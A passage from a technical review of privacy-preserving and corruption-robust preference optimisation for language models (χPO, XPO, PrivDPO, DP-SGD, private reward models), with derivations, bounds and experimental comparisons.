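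$$J(\pi_c)-J(\hat\pi)\lesssim\kappa\,c(\varepsilon)\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}},$$

which is the SquareχPO bound without corruption.

The debiased log loss still has the practical advantage of being convex in the margin, because it is the ordinary logistic loss plus a linear term. With log-linear policies and DPO's implicit reward, a standard optimiser can therefore find its minimum. The PrivχPO and SquareχPO losses are not convex, because they are bounded functions of the margin, and a bounded convex function on the whole line must be constant. However, they avoid the weakness of rDPO with flexible networks, where ever larger margins keep lowering the loss.

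Weng and colleagues leave open how the log loss behaves under Huber corruption, because the log loss is unbounded. But the clip in χPO limits it to about 2.1 when R_max = 1 and 6.0 when R_max = 3. A calculation that is not in the paper suggests that this limit is enough to control the error from corruption. With unlimited data and no privacy, comparing KL divergences shows that maximum likelihood estimates the win probabilities with a root-mean-square error of at most 2.6α when R_max = 1 and 4.3α when R_max = 3. The corresponding bound for the squared loss is 2α. The error under the log loss therefore seems to depend on α in the same way, with a constant that grows with the range of rewards.

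### Collecting labels during training

The bounds so far depend on how well a fixed dataset covers the comparison policy. Weng and colleagues also analyse online training, where the developer collects new comparisons in each of T rounds. They modify XPO, an online variant of DPO. In each round, a user sees one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy, picks the better one, and sends a randomised label. The developer then updates the policy using a loss with an extra term that encourages it to explore responses unlike the reference policy's.

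PrivXPO uses the likelihood of the randomised labels and covers privacy alone. SquareXPO uses the squared loss and also handles corruption. For SquareXPO with corruption first, the regularised gap satisfies

$$J_\beta(\pi^\star)-J_\beta(\hat\pi)\lesssim\kappa_{\mathrm{cov}}\left(c(\varepsilon)\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\Pi|T/\delta)}{T}}+\alpha\right),$$

and c(ε)α replaces α when corruption comes last. The factor κ_cov contains the square root of the coverability coefficient, which is the all-policy coverage that the best possible data distribution would achieve. It depends on the policy class and not on any existing dataset, so exploration removes the need for good data at the start. The result also allows an attacker to choose the bad distribution in each round after seeing the earlier rounds. Both algorithms return whichever of the reference policy and the T updated policies scores highest on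 the regularised objective, which the developer would have to measure separately.

The paper's appendix gives faster rates for the regularised gap, of order c(ε)²/(βT) for privacy alone. These match the squared-error argument for log-linear policies. The rates with corruption include a term α²/(βT), which would vanish as T grows. That contradicts both the regression lemma and the example of identical data above, so the term is probably missing a factor of T and should be α²/β.

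### Preferences without a reward

Zhou and colleagues also adapt Iterative χPO, the self-play method for circular preferences. Only its first step, which estimates a preference function, uses human labels. They replace this step with a regression of the rescaled labels c(ε)z_i on pairs of responses, and leave the self-play step, which uses m unlabelled pairs, unchanged.

The same regression lemma covers the new step. Let 𝓛 be the class of candidate preference functions, k = log(|Π|/δ) and k′ = k + log|𝓛|. If corruption comes first, the duality gap is at most of order

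$$\min_{C\ge1}\left\{\mathrm{extra}(C)+C\left(\frac{V_{\max}\,k}{\sqrt m}+c(\varepsilon)\sqrt{\frac{k'}{n}}+\sqrt{\alpha k}\right)\right\}.$$

The term extra(C) is the additional advantage of rivals outside the coverage radius C. If the labels are privatised before they are corrupted, c(ε)α replaces α under the last root. Privacy and corruption increase the error that a large radius adds to the bound, so the best C is smaller than with clean labels and the guarantee covers fewer rivals.

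The last term also contains the logarithm k, unlike the corresponding term in the reward-based bound. With α = 0.05 and k = 1,000, the term is about 7, far above the largest possible duality gap. The logarithm comes from self-play, where the learner samples only one opposing response per round and the proof limits the number of rounds when the estimated preferences are inaccurate. The sharper regression lemma also applies to the estimation step and should reduce √α to α in this term, although Weng and colleagues state their results only for Bradley–Terry preferences.

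### Experiments

Zhou and colleagues tested both orders on 1,697 financial questions that GPT-4o wrote, each with a preferred cautious answer and a rejected risky one. They trained GPT-2 Large at ε = 0.5 and α = 0.1, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model compared the responses with those of the supervised model. The table gives average win rates over five seeds.

| Order | χPO (%) | SquareχPO (%) |
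|---|---|---|
| Corruption then privacy | 64.2 | 67.0 |
| Privacy then corruption | 59.8 | 60.0 |

Both methods did worse when corruption came last, as the theory predicts. But the experiment used a mild form of corruption that reversed the true label with probability α. This leaves 40% of labels reversed if corruption comes first and 44% if it comes last, so the result mainly shows that more reversals do more harm. SquareχPO's advantage is also small given that the test set had about 170 prompts, and it almost disappears when corruption comes last.

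Weng and colleagues compared the three losses for private labels on PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of safety judgements. They kept the pairs in which exactly one response was safe and drew 1,697 of these 10,813 pairs, using 1,442 for training, 85 for validation and 170 for testing. They labelled the safe response as preferred, and randomised response at ε = 0.5 then reversed about 38% of the labels. All three methods used GPT-2 Large, the χPO penalty and β = 0.01. The same Llama model compared each method's responses with the supervised model's 850 times, across five random draws of the private labels.

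| Loss | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood (PrivχPO) | 61.45 ± 2.81 |
| Debiased log loss | 61.95 ± 2.50 |
| Squared loss (SquareχPO) | 61.64 ± 2.25 |

The differences are much smaller than the variation between draws, which agrees with the theory that all three losses have the same rate. However, the comparison has no run with clean labels, so it cannot show how much privacy worsened the results. It also has no run that ignores the randomisation, so it cannot show whether any correction was needed. This matters because Im and Li found that uncorrected losses can tolerate many random flips when training is short.

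Neither experiment was private end to end, because the researchers first fine-tuned the supervised model on the preferred responses, and choosing those responses requires the raw labels. Weng and colleagues note that the privacy guarantee holds only if no later step has access to the raw labels. A private deployment would need a supervised model trained on other data, or on responses chosen without using the annotators' preferences.

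## PrivDPO: private preference labels in large-model training

The private-label experiments described so far used GPT-2 Large, and their supervised stage relied on the raw labels. Jiang and colleagues address both limitations by testing PrivDPO on models with up to 32 billion parameters after a supervised stage that ignores the labels. PrivDPO randomises the gradient of the DPO loss instead of the labels. A short derivation shows that this produces exactly the gradients of rDPO's debiased loss on labels from randomised response, although Jiang and colleagues present it as an advantage over randomised response.

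### What preference privacy protects

Preference privacy treats the prompt and both responses as public, so the only secret is which response the annotator preferred. Let t = (x, y_w, y_l) be a comparison and t′ = (x, y_l, y_w) the same comparison with the preference reversed. A randomised mechanism M satisfies ε-preference privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of outputs,

$$P[M(t)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,P[M(t')\in S].$$

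This is label privacy for a single comparison, with δ = 0. Jiang and colleagues claim only the mechanism as new. *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback* (Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan, 2023) had already applied label privacy to reward models, and *PROPS* (Teku, Tian and colleagues, 2025) had defined it for language-model alignment.

The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows all the text and sees every checkpoint as well as the final model. Whatever the attacker believed about a label beforehand, seeing the models can change their odds by a factor of at most e^ε. At ε = 1, an attacker who was 80% sure that an annotator preferred A would end up between about 60% and 92% sure.

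The guarantee covers one comparison, so it weakens for an annotator who labels many. By the basic composition rule that Teku and colleagues describe, k labels at ε each have a total privacy loss of kε. With 100 labels at ε = 0.5, the total is 50, which gives no real protection to something that influences every choice, such as the annotator's politics. At ε = 0.1, the total is 10. A tighter composition rule lowers that total to about 5.8 but allows a failure probability of one in 100,000. Jiang and colleagues leave protection of whole users to future work.

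Preference privacy also does not protect sensitive text. In *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, Cho and Sun (2026) give the example of a prompt that states the user's age, job, region, diagnosis and medication, which together could identify the person.

### How a label affects the gradient

Let m be the implicit reward of y_w minus that of y_l, and define

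$$v=\nabla_\theta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)},\qquad\psi=\sigma(-m).$$

Here ψ is the probability, implied by the current policy, that y_l beats y_w. It is unrelated to the feature vector in the section on log-linear policies. At the start of training, m is 0 and ψ is 0.5 for every pair.

The gradient of the DPO loss is −βψv. Reversing the label changes m to −m and v to −v, so the gradient becomes

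$$-\beta(1-\psi)(-v)=-\beta(\psi-1)v.$$

Both gradients lie on the same line, whose direction depends only on the text and the current weights. Reversing the label changes the coefficient of v from ψ to ψ − 1. Hiding the label therefore requires noise only along this line, whereas methods that protect the whole record add noise in every direction. This follows from the form of the DPO loss alone, so it holds for any network.

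### The mechanism

PrivDPO replaces the coefficient ψ with a random value:

$$\tilde\psi=\begin{cases}\psi+\dfrac{1}{e^\varepsilon-1}&\text{with probability }\dfrac{e^\varepsilon}{e^\varepsilon+1},\\[2ex]\psi-1-\dfrac{1}{e^\varepsilon-1}&\text{with probability }\dfrac{1}{e^\varepsilon+1}.\end{cases}$$

The second value equals ψ − e^ε/(e^ε − 1). The average error is therefore

$$\frac{e^\varepsilon}{e^\varepsilon+1}\cdot\frac{1}{e^\varepsilon-1}-\frac{1}{e^\varepsilon+1}\cdot\frac{e^\varepsilon}{e^\varepsilon-1}=0,$$

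so the noisy gradient is unbiased.

To check privacy, suppose the label is reversed. The mechanism then starts from 1 − ψ in the direction −v. Its more likely output is 1 − ψ + 1/(e^ε − 1) in that direction, which equals ψ − 1 − 1/(e^ε − 1) in the direction v. Its less likely output is ψ + 1/(e^ε − 1) in the direction v. Both labels therefore give the same two possible gradients with their probabilities swapped, and the ratio between those probabilities is exactly e^ε.

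At ε = 1, 1/(e^ε − 1) is 0.582. With ψ = 0.5, the possible coefficients are 1.082 and −1.082.

| Annotator's choice | Probability of 1.082 | Probability of −1.082 | Average coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| y_w over y_l | 73.1% | 26.9% | 0.5 |
| y_l over y_w | 26.9% | 73.1% | −0.5 |

The noise has a standard deviation of e^(ε/2)/(e^ε − 1) for every ψ, which is 0.96 at ε = 1 and 1.98 at ε = 0.5. The true coefficient is at most 1 in absolute value, so a single noisy gradient estimates the right update poorly, and training has to average over many pairs.

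### Rescaling the loss

Changing each pair's gradient separately is impractical for a large model. A single gradient for a 32-billion-parameter model takes more than 100 GB of memory in single precision, and training software normally splits it across several GPUs. PrivDPO instead multiplies each pair's loss by ψ̃/ψ and treats this weight as a constant when differentiating. This changes the gradient from −βψv to −βψ̃v, as required.

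The weights average 1, but individual weights can be large. At ε = 1, the weights are 2.16 and −2.16 for a pair with ψ = 0.5, and 6.8 and −14.8 for a pair with ψ = 0.1. A negative weight moves the policy towards the response the annotator rejected.

The supervised stage must also avoid the labels, so Jiang and colleagues train it on both responses equally:

$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)+\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big].$$

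Swapping the responses leaves this loss unchanged, so the stage uses none of the privacy budget. It teaches the model the data's format and subject matter but not which answers are better. It also brings the reference policy closer to the distribution that produced the pairs, as most of the theorems assume.

### The same gradients as rDPO

Suppose that the software first applies randomised response to the label, with flip rate γ = 1/(1 + e^ε), and then uses rDPO's debiased loss. Write m̃ for the margin in the reported order. The debiased loss is

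$$\hat\ell(\tilde m)=\ell(\tilde m)-\frac{\gamma}{1-2\gamma}\,\tilde m,\qquad\frac{\gamma}{1-2\gamma}=\frac{1}{e^\varepsilon-1},$$

and its derivative with respect to m̃ is −[σ(−m̃) + 1/(e^ε − 1)]. Since the gradient of m is βv, the two possible reports give these gradients:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{true label, }\tilde m=m:&\quad-\beta\Big(\psi+\frac{1}{e^\varepsilon-1}\Big)v,\\\text{flipped label, }\tilde m=-m:&\quad\beta\Big(1-\psi+\frac{1}{e^\varepsilon-1}\Big)v=-\beta\Big(\psi-1-\frac{1}{e^\varepsilon-1}\Big)v.\end{aligned}$$

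These are PrivDPO's two outputs, and they occur with the same probabilities, e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and 1/(1 + e^ε). In a single pass over the data with the same random draws, the two methods make identical updates.

The PrivDPO paper does not include this derivation or cite *Provably Robust DPO*. The debiased loss is post-processing, because it uses only the reported label and public text, although an appendix to the paper says that removing the bias of randomised response takes more than simple post-processing of the flipped labels. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues had already shown that the weight in rDPO's gradient exceeds that in DPO's by γ/(1 − 2γ), the same constant that PrivDPO adds. For linear reward models, Chowdhury and colleagues derived the same gradient in 2023, apart from a constant factor of 1 − 2γ, and also used it in a single pass over the data.

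The equivalence fits the earlier result that every ε-private mechanism for a binary label is randomised response followed by further processing. PrivDPO therefore has an advantage only over randomised response with an uncorrected loss.

### Practical consequences

PrivDPO as published needs the annotator's true choice to compute ψ, so annotators have to trust the trainer. With randomised response, software can flip the label before it leaves the annotator's device, and the trainer can still compute the same gradients. The debiased loss also doesn't divide by ψ, so it avoids the large weights above.

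If annotators trust the trainer, less noise might be enough. For linear rewards and small ε, Chowdhury and colleagues found that local label privacy adds an error of order 1/(ε√n), whereas central label privacy adds only about 1/(εn). Their central method adds noise once to a convex loss and protects only the final estimate, so it does not carry over directly to a large network or to published checkpoints. Still, the comparison suggests that PrivDPO has the larger error of local privacy even though it requires annotators to trust the trainer.

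The equivalence matters more when training lasts several epochs. PrivDPO draws fresh noise each time it uses a pair, so the ε values add up, whereas randomising a label once gives a total privacy loss of ε.

Suppose a developer wants three epochs with a total of ε = 1. Adding fresh noise in each epoch requires ε = 1/3 per epoch, which gives a noise variance of 8.9. Averaging over the three epochs reduces the variance to about 3.0, still more than three times the 0.92 for a label randomised once at ε = 1. However, a large network can memorise the flips if the labels are fixed, so long training still needs the extra constraint that rDPO needs.

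Jiang and colleagues also say that their analysis does not directly extend to DPO variants such as IPO, because it depends on the exact form of the DPO loss. By contrast, the privacy guarantee of randomised response holds for any loss, and rDPO's correction also covers IPO's squared loss.

### What the gradient bound guarantees

The main utility result, Theorem 4.2, concerns one batch of m comparisons (m is the batch size here, not the margin). Let g be the average PrivDPO gradient over the batch, g* the average without privacy, and u a direction of length 1 chosen in advance. With probability at least 1 − δ,

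$$|u^\top(g-g^*)|\le\frac\beta m\left[\sqrt{\frac{2e^\varepsilon}{(e^\varepsilon-1)^2}\sum_{i=1}^m(u^\top v_i)^2\log\frac2\delta}+\frac{e^\varepsilon}{e^\varepsilon-1}\cdot\frac{\max_i|u^\top v_i|}{3}\log\frac2\delta\right].$$

The proof applies Bernstein's inequality, which bounds a sum of independent errors using their variance and their largest size. The errors have mean zero, so the first term shrinks as 1/√m. Uncorrected randomised response adds a bias that does not shrink as the batch grows.

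The experiments used batches of 64. In the most favourable case, every pair moves the policy by the same amount in the direction u. In units of β times that amount, the true coefficient is 0.5 at the start of training. With δ = 0.05, the bound on the error is 0.36 at ε = 1 and 0.72 at ε = 0.5. The second bound exceeds the true coefficient, so at ε = 0.5 the noise could reverse the update. If pairs move the policy in opposite directions, the true gradient is smaller but the bound stays the same. PrivDPO therefore relies on errors cancelling over thousands of batches, which the theorem does not cover.

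Jiang and colleagues also give a bound on the length of the whole error vector that depends on the largest eigenvalue of the covariance of the v_i. This is too optimistic in general. Because the errors are independent and average zero, the expected squared length is exactly

$$\mathbb E\lVert g-g^*\rVert^2=\frac{\beta^2}{m^2}\cdot\frac{e^\varepsilon}{(e^\varepsilon-1)^2}\sum_{i=1}^m\lVert v_i\rVert^2,$$

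which depends on the sum of all the eigenvalues. The two are close only when one direction dominates. In the paper's measurement, the top 20 directions accounted for 89% of the variation, but it used only 32 gradients, which cannot span more than 32 directions.

Neither result bounds the suboptimality gap. A bound on the error of one gradient does not account for the effects of many updates, coverage or whether the policy class contains the target, all of which affect a policy's reward. For log-linear policies, the equivalence with rDPO makes it possible to apply the theorem of Ray Chowdhury and colleagues, which bounds the loss in expected reward if training reaches the exact minimum. Privacy multiplies the theorem's statistical term by c(ε). For a single pass over the data, Chowdhury and colleagues bound the error in a linear reward's coefficients by order c(ε)/√n, up to a very slowly growing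 factor, if the data cover every feature direction.

They also prove a lower bound for linear rewards. With d features, no estimator with ε-private local labels can have an expected squared error, weighted by the feature covariance, below order

$$\frac dn+\frac{d}{(e^\varepsilon-1)^2n}.$$

Ignoring constants, the second term is about a third of the first at ε = 1 and 2.4 times the first at ε = 0.5. A better algorithm could therefore improve the constants but not remove the error that privacy adds.

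### Accuracy and reward margins

Jiang and colleagues used three datasets: Anthropic's HH dialogues (161,000 comparisons), Reddit summaries (92,000) and UltraFeedback (64,000). The main runs trained models of about three billion parameters from the Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 families for one epoch, with β = 0.1. The private baselines included uncorrected randomised response and two standard mechanisms for numerical data, Duchi's and Piecewise. Both mechanisms give unbiased estimates of ψ but are designed for any value between −1 and 1. At ε = 1 and ψ = 0.5, this makes their noise variance more than four times PrivDPO's.

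The table gives results for Qwen2.5-3B on held-out HH comparisons. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the response the annotator preferred has the higher implicit reward, and the margin is the average difference between the two implicit rewards.

| Method | Accuracy, ε = 0.5 (%) | Margin, ε = 0.5 | Accuracy, ε = 1 (%) | Margin, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised response, uncorrected | 58.6 | 0.040 | 60.3 | 0.109 |
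| Duchi | 56.9 | 0.083 | 59.5 | 0.138 |
| Piecewise | 56.1 | 0.041 | 59.2 | 0.115 |
| PrivDPO | 59.4 | 0.154 | 63.6 | 0.316 |

Non-private DPO reached an accuracy of 64.8% and a margin of 0.393. At ε = 1, PrivDPO came within 1.2 points of that accuracy, although its 161,000 noisy labels carry only about as much information as 34,000 clean ones when preferences are evenly split. Running DPO on 34,000 clean comparisons would have helped show whether PrivDPO came this close because of its method or because the task needs little data.

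The margins exaggerate PrivDPO's advantage over randomised response. When margins are small, random flips divide the margin that DPO learns by about c(ε), which is 2.16 at ε = 1. A margin of 0.393 would therefore fall to about 0.18 even with unlimited data, but the same response would still score higher. A developer could roughly undo the shrinkage by lowering β from 0.1 to 0.046, but Jiang and colleagues did not tune the settings for any method.

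Accuracy is a fairer measure, and the gains in accuracy are smaller. PrivDPO was more accurate than uncorrected randomised response in all 18 combinations of model, dataset and ε, by 0.4 to 4.1 points. At ε = 1, the lead averaged 1.4 points and was largest for Qwen2.5-3B on HH, at 3.3 points. Despite its bias, randomised response was more accurate than both Duchi's mechanism and Piecewise in five of the six HH settings.

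Most results come from a single random seed. Jiang and colleagues report that preliminary runs with other seeds had a standard deviation of about 1% in accuracy and less than 5% in margin. Many of the accuracy differences are therefore not much larger than the variation between seeds, but their consistent direction suggests a real effect.

The size of the effect is harder to explain because these experiments use the AdamW optimiser. At the start of training, PrivDPO's gradients are exactly c(ε) times those of uncorrected randomised response with the same flips. AdamW divides each gradient by its recent size, which almost cancels a constant factor. The correction can therefore make a difference only after the margins have moved away from zero.

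The paper does not compare PrivDPO with rDPO, which would have given the same results apart from random variation. It also leaves out PROPS, which trains a first model on half of the randomised labels, then combines that model's predictions with the randomised labels in the other half. Jiang and colleagues object that PROPS needs several training stages and uses some raw labels in supervised fine-tuning.

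### Judged responses and the attack test

GPT-4.1 compared the responses of models trained at ε = 0.5. The table gives PrivDPO's win rate on HH dialogues.

| PrivDPO against | Pythia 2.8B (%) | Qwen2.5 3B (%) | Llama 3.2 3B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model trained on both responses | 61.3 | 74.5 | 72.8 |
| Randomised response, uncorrected | 57.7 | 69.6 | 63.5 |
| DPO without privacy | 40.2 | 48.7 | 42.7 |

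Models trained with PrivDPO clearly learned something about people's preferences, but privacy still reduced performance, especially for Pythia and Llama. On UltraFeedback, PrivDPO won just over 49% of comparisons with ordinary DPO for all three models. The ordinary DPO runs started from a model fine-tuned only on preferred responses, so these figures combine the effects of private labels and the private supervised stage.

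Jiang and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could recover the labels. The attacker guesses that the annotator preferred whichever response gained more log-probability relative to the base model. To separate memorisation from general knowledge of human preferences, they measured how much training improved the attacker's accuracy on training pairs and subtracted the improvement on test pairs. At ε = 0.5, the difference was between 0.01 and 0.85 percentage points for PrivDPO on the three datasets, compared with 7.4 to 9.8 points for ordinary DPO. Uncorrected randomised response gave 0.17 to 0.87 points, as expected for a method with the same privacy guarantee.

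The attack is too weak to test the guarantee. For an attacker who would otherwise be guessing, ε = 0.5 allows an accuracy of up to 62%, or 12 points above chance. The attack stays below that limit even against ordinary DPO, which has no privacy protection. Jiang and colleagues describe it as a sanity check, not a worst case.

### Training at 32 billion parameters

The largest runs used Qwen2.5 models on HH at ε = 0.5.

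| Parameters | Randomised response: accuracy (%) | PrivDPO: accuracy (%) | Randomised response: margin | PrivDPO: margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 58.6 | 59.4 | 0.040 | 0.154 |
| 7 billion | 58.9 | 63.2 | 0.085 | 0.383 |
| 14 billion | 59.1 | 65.6 | 0.081 | 0.388 |
| 32 billion | 55.5 | 65.2 | 0.056 | 0.358 |

PrivDPO took almost the same time to train as ordinary DPO, and beat the supervised model in more than 70% of judged comparisons. These runs are good evidence that label privacy is practical at this scale, and the equivalence suggests that rDPO with randomised response would be just as practical. However, the accuracy and margin results for the three larger models don't include a non-private DPO run, so they do not show how much privacy reduced accuracy or margins. PrivDPO's lead over randomised response grows from 0.8 points to 9.7, partly because randomised response did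 worse at 32 billion parameters than at 3 billion. Shrinking margins alone would not explain that drop in accuracy, and repeated runs would be needed to tell whether it was due to chance.

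## Privacy for the whole record: prompt, responses and label

Jiang and colleagues accept that label privacy is not enough when a user's own conversation becomes training data. The prompt may describe an illness or a legal dispute, and the responses often repeat the details, so the prompt, responses and label all need protection.

Randomising a whole conversation on the user's device would destroy most of its content, so the methods below use central privacy, where the trainer sees the raw data. They differ in where they add the randomness. Zhou and colleagues draw the policy at random, and the standard method for neural networks adds noise to every gradient. Cho and Sun make only the reward model private. Gao and Yang (2026), in *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment*, generate artificial comparisons that can be used in ordinary training.

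| Method | Bound on the final policy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of policy | Yes, for general policy classes | No practical way to compute it |
| Noise in every gradient | None for neural networks | Slower training and lower accuracy |
| Private reward model | Yes, for linear rewards | Several responses generated per answer |
| Private synthetic data | None | Needs public prompts and a good generator |

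All four protect a single record rather than all the records one person contributes. Cho and Sun describe the end user as the person to protect, but their definition compares datasets that differ in a single prompt, pair of responses and label. As with label privacy, the guarantee weakens for a user who contributes many records. The supervised stage also needs protection if it uses the same conversations.

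### Drawing the policy at random

The central version of SquareχPO uses the local version's squared loss without the factor c(ε), because the labels are no longer randomised. The total loss L(π) is the sum of [2p_i(π) − 1 − z_i]² over all comparisons, where p_i(π) is again the implied win probability and z_i is the recorded label, coded as 1 or −1.

Zhou and colleagues then draw a policy from the class with probability

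$$P(\pi)=\frac{e^{-\varepsilon L(\pi)/8}}{\sum_{\pi'\in\Pi}e^{-\varepsilon L(\pi')/8}}.$$

This is the exponential mechanism, a standard tool in differential privacy. Policies that fit the data well are more likely to be chosen, but every policy has some chance.

The privacy proof relies on the loss being bounded. Both 2p_i − 1 and z_i lie between −1 and 1, so each term of the sum lies between 0 and 4. Replacing one record therefore changes L(π) by at most 4 and the numerator by a factor of at most e^(ε/2). The denominator also changes by at most that factor, so the probability of any policy changes by a factor of at most e^ε, which gives pure differential privacy, with no allowance δ.

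The same mechanism would also be private if it used χPO's clipped log loss, with ε/(4R_max) in the exponent, because replacing one record changes that loss by at most 2R_max.

To see what privacy costs, consider a policy whose loss exceeds the smallest loss by t. Its probability is at most e^(−εt/8) times that of the best-fitting policy. Adding this up over the class shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen policy's excess loss is at most

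$$\frac8\varepsilon\log\frac{|\Pi|}{\delta}.$$

With log(|Π|/δ) = 1,000, n = 100,000 and ε = 1, this is 0.08 per comparison. Privacy thus adds a term of order log(|Π|/δ)/(nε) to the mean squared error. Taking the square root leads to Theorem 3.7, which holds under χPO's conditions for a suitable β:

$$J(\pi_c)-J(\hat\pi)\lesssim\kappa\left(\Big(1+\frac1{\sqrt\varepsilon}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}+\sqrt\alpha\right).$$

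The factor κ is the same as in the local bound, so the data only need to cover the comparison policy. The last term accounts for a fraction α of corrupted labels.

At ε = 0.1, the factor 1 + 1/√ε is 4.2, while the local factor c(ε) is 20. Ignoring other constants, central privacy multiplies the required sample size by about 17 and local label privacy by 401, even though the central guarantee also covers the prompt and responses. At ε = 1, the two factors are nearly equal.

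Earlier work by Chowdhury and colleagues and by Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen studied linear rewards under central privacy with δ > 0. According to Zhou and colleagues, privacy adds an error of order (d log(1/δ))^(1/4)/√(nε) in that work, where d is the number of features and δ is the privacy allowance. SquareχPO's term for linear rewards is √d/√(nε). With d = 1,000 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the numerators are 10.4 and 31.6, so the pure guarantee (δ = 0) makes the error term about three times larger.

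The obstacle is computation, because the denominator requires the loss of every policy in the class, and a class with log|Π| = 1,000 contains about 10⁴³⁴ policies. Gradient descent can find a policy with a low loss without examining the others, but the privacy proof depends on drawing policies with the right probabilities. A sampler that explores the class step by step would draw from a somewhat different distribution and need its own privacy proof. The loss is also not convex, so standard results do not guarantee that such a sampler would quickly get close to the target distribution. Zhou and colleagues present the theorem as a benchmark for future algorithms.

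### Adding noise to every gradient

Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD) is practical for neural networks. For each example in a batch of m, the trainer computes the gradient g_i and shortens it if it is longer than a limit C. The trainer then adds Gaussian noise to the sum:

$$g=\frac1m\left[\sum_{i=1}^m g_i\min\left\{1,\frac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\right\}+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2C^2I)\right].$$

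Clipping limits the influence of any one record, and the noise masks the influence that remains. The trainer calculates the total ε from σ, the batch size and the number of steps.

The noise affects every weight. With three billion weights, a batch of 64 and σ = 0.5, the noise vector is about 430 times as long as the clipping limit, which the average clipped gradient cannot exceed. Training can still work because most of this noise falls in directions that barely change the model's responses.

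Jiang and colleagues used DP-SGD to train the three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with DPO on Anthropic's HH dialogues. Even at ε = 16, which lets an attacker's odds change by a factor of almost nine million, the model learned very little in one epoch.

| Measure | DP-SGD, ε = 16 | DPO without privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out pairs | 55% | 64% |
| Reward margin | 0.01 | 0.39 |
| DPO loss (0.693 before training) | 0.688 | 0.62 |

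Changing the clipping limit from 0.1 to 100 made no clear difference. Training took six times as long as ordinary DPO and needed more than 80 GB of memory per GPU because the implementation kept a full copy of the model on each one. Jiang and colleagues report similar results for Llama 3.2 and Pythia models of about the same size.

Gao and Yang got much better results with DP-SGD, which they used as a baseline for their own method. They ran private supervised fine-tuning on half of the records and private DPO on the other half. They used GPT-4o to compare the model's responses with the preferred responses in the test set.

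| Model and dataset | Initial win rate (%) | DP-SGD, ε = 4 (%) | Without privacy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B, HH dialogues | 12.1 | 36.7 | 38.7 |
| Pythia 2.8B, Reddit summaries | 11.6 | 63.0 | 64.5 |
| Pythia 2.8B, OpenAssistant | 2.1 | 6.1 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3 4B, OpenAssistant | 48.2 | 54.9 | 59.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B, OpenAssistant | 7.3 | 30.1 | 33.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, OpenAssistant | 16.2 | 45.8 | 59.1 |

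Part of the improvement came from the supervised stage, which alone raised Pythia's win rate on HH to 31.3%. But on Reddit summaries, the supervised stage reached only 22.5% and private DPO added 40 percentage points, so DPO can learn under DP-SGD.

The training settings probably explain much of the difference. Gao and Yang searched over learning rates and clipping limits. For Pythia's DPO stage, they chose a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and trained for three epochs. Jiang and colleagues list a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and one epoch for all their experiments. This explanation is uncertain because the two papers measure different things and neither tests the other's settings.

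Memory use also depends on the software. Gao and Yang were able to train a model with eight billion parameters by using ghost clipping, which calculates the length of each example's gradient without storing the gradient, and code that splits the model across GPUs.

### Making only the reward model private

Cho and Sun's method uses the preference data once, to train a reward model with DP-SGD. The reward is linear in features from a frozen network. The policy π̂ is then the regularised optimum used to derive DPO, with the fitted reward in place of the true one.

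The policy step needs no further noise, by the post-processing property of differential privacy, because it does not use the private records again. If f is any procedure that turns a reward model into a policy, the policy lies in a set S exactly when the reward model lies in the set that f maps into S. The privacy inequality for reward models holds for that set, so the policy has the same ε and δ.

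Computing the regularised optimum is infeasible for a language model, so Cho and Sun use best-of-N sampling, which generates N responses from the reference model and selects the one with the highest reward. In their example, a user asks for a company founder's phone number. With two or four candidates, the selected response contained an invented number, and with eight or more it was a refusal. To avoid generating eight responses for every answer, a developer could instead train a policy against the private reward on public prompts, which would also be post-processing.

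Cho and Sun argue that private training suits rewards better than policies because the gradient of log π is unbounded as π approaches zero. This argument is too general, since the gradient of π in a softmax policy shrinks along with π, so a small probability alone does not make the gradient of log π large. For a log-linear policy, the gradient of the log-ratio between two responses is their feature difference, which is bounded in the same way as the gradient of a linear reward difference. The practical advantage of their method comes from training one linear layer on fixed features instead of training a whole network.

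#### The upper and lower bounds

The upper bound applies to the exact regularised optimum for the fitted reward and not to best-of-N. It assumes that the true reward is linear in d features, that the reference policy's responses vary in every feature direction, and that one constant bounds π/π_ref for every policy in the class. With high probability, up to constants and logarithms,

$$J_\beta(\pi^\star)-J_\beta(\hat\pi)\lesssim\frac{d}{\beta n}+\frac{d}{\beta n^2\varepsilon^2}.$$

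The first term is the usual statistical error, and the second is the error added for privacy. One record can move the fitted coefficients by an amount of order 1/n, so noise of order 1/(nε) per coefficient is enough to hide that record's effect. The regularised gap depends on the squared error, and the squared noise adds up to order d/(n²ε²) over d coefficients.

Ignoring constants, the privacy term is smaller than the statistical term once n exceeds 1/ε², which is 100 comparisons at ε = 0.1. But the constants depend on λ, the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance of feature differences, which is at most 0.004 with 1,000 features and feature vectors of length at most 1. The usual proof divides by the curvature of the loss, which is proportional to λ, once to bound the excess loss and again to bound the coefficients. This multiplies the privacy term by at least 62,500. At n = 100,000, ε =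 1 and β = 0.1, the privacy term rises from 0.000001 to 0.06, while the statistical term is 0.1 before its own constants are included. At a failure probability of 5%, the theorem needs about 79,000 comparisons to apply.

Cho and Sun's synthetic tests suggest that these constants matter. With seven features, 1,000 comparisons and β = 1, the gap fell from 0.043 at ε = 1 to 0.020 at ε = 2. If privacy stopped affecting the gap after 1/ε² comparisons, doubling ε would have changed it very little.

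They also prove a lower bound for every (ε, δ)-private algorithm with ε at most 1 and δ at most ε. For fixed β and n at least of order d, the worst-case expected gap is at least of order

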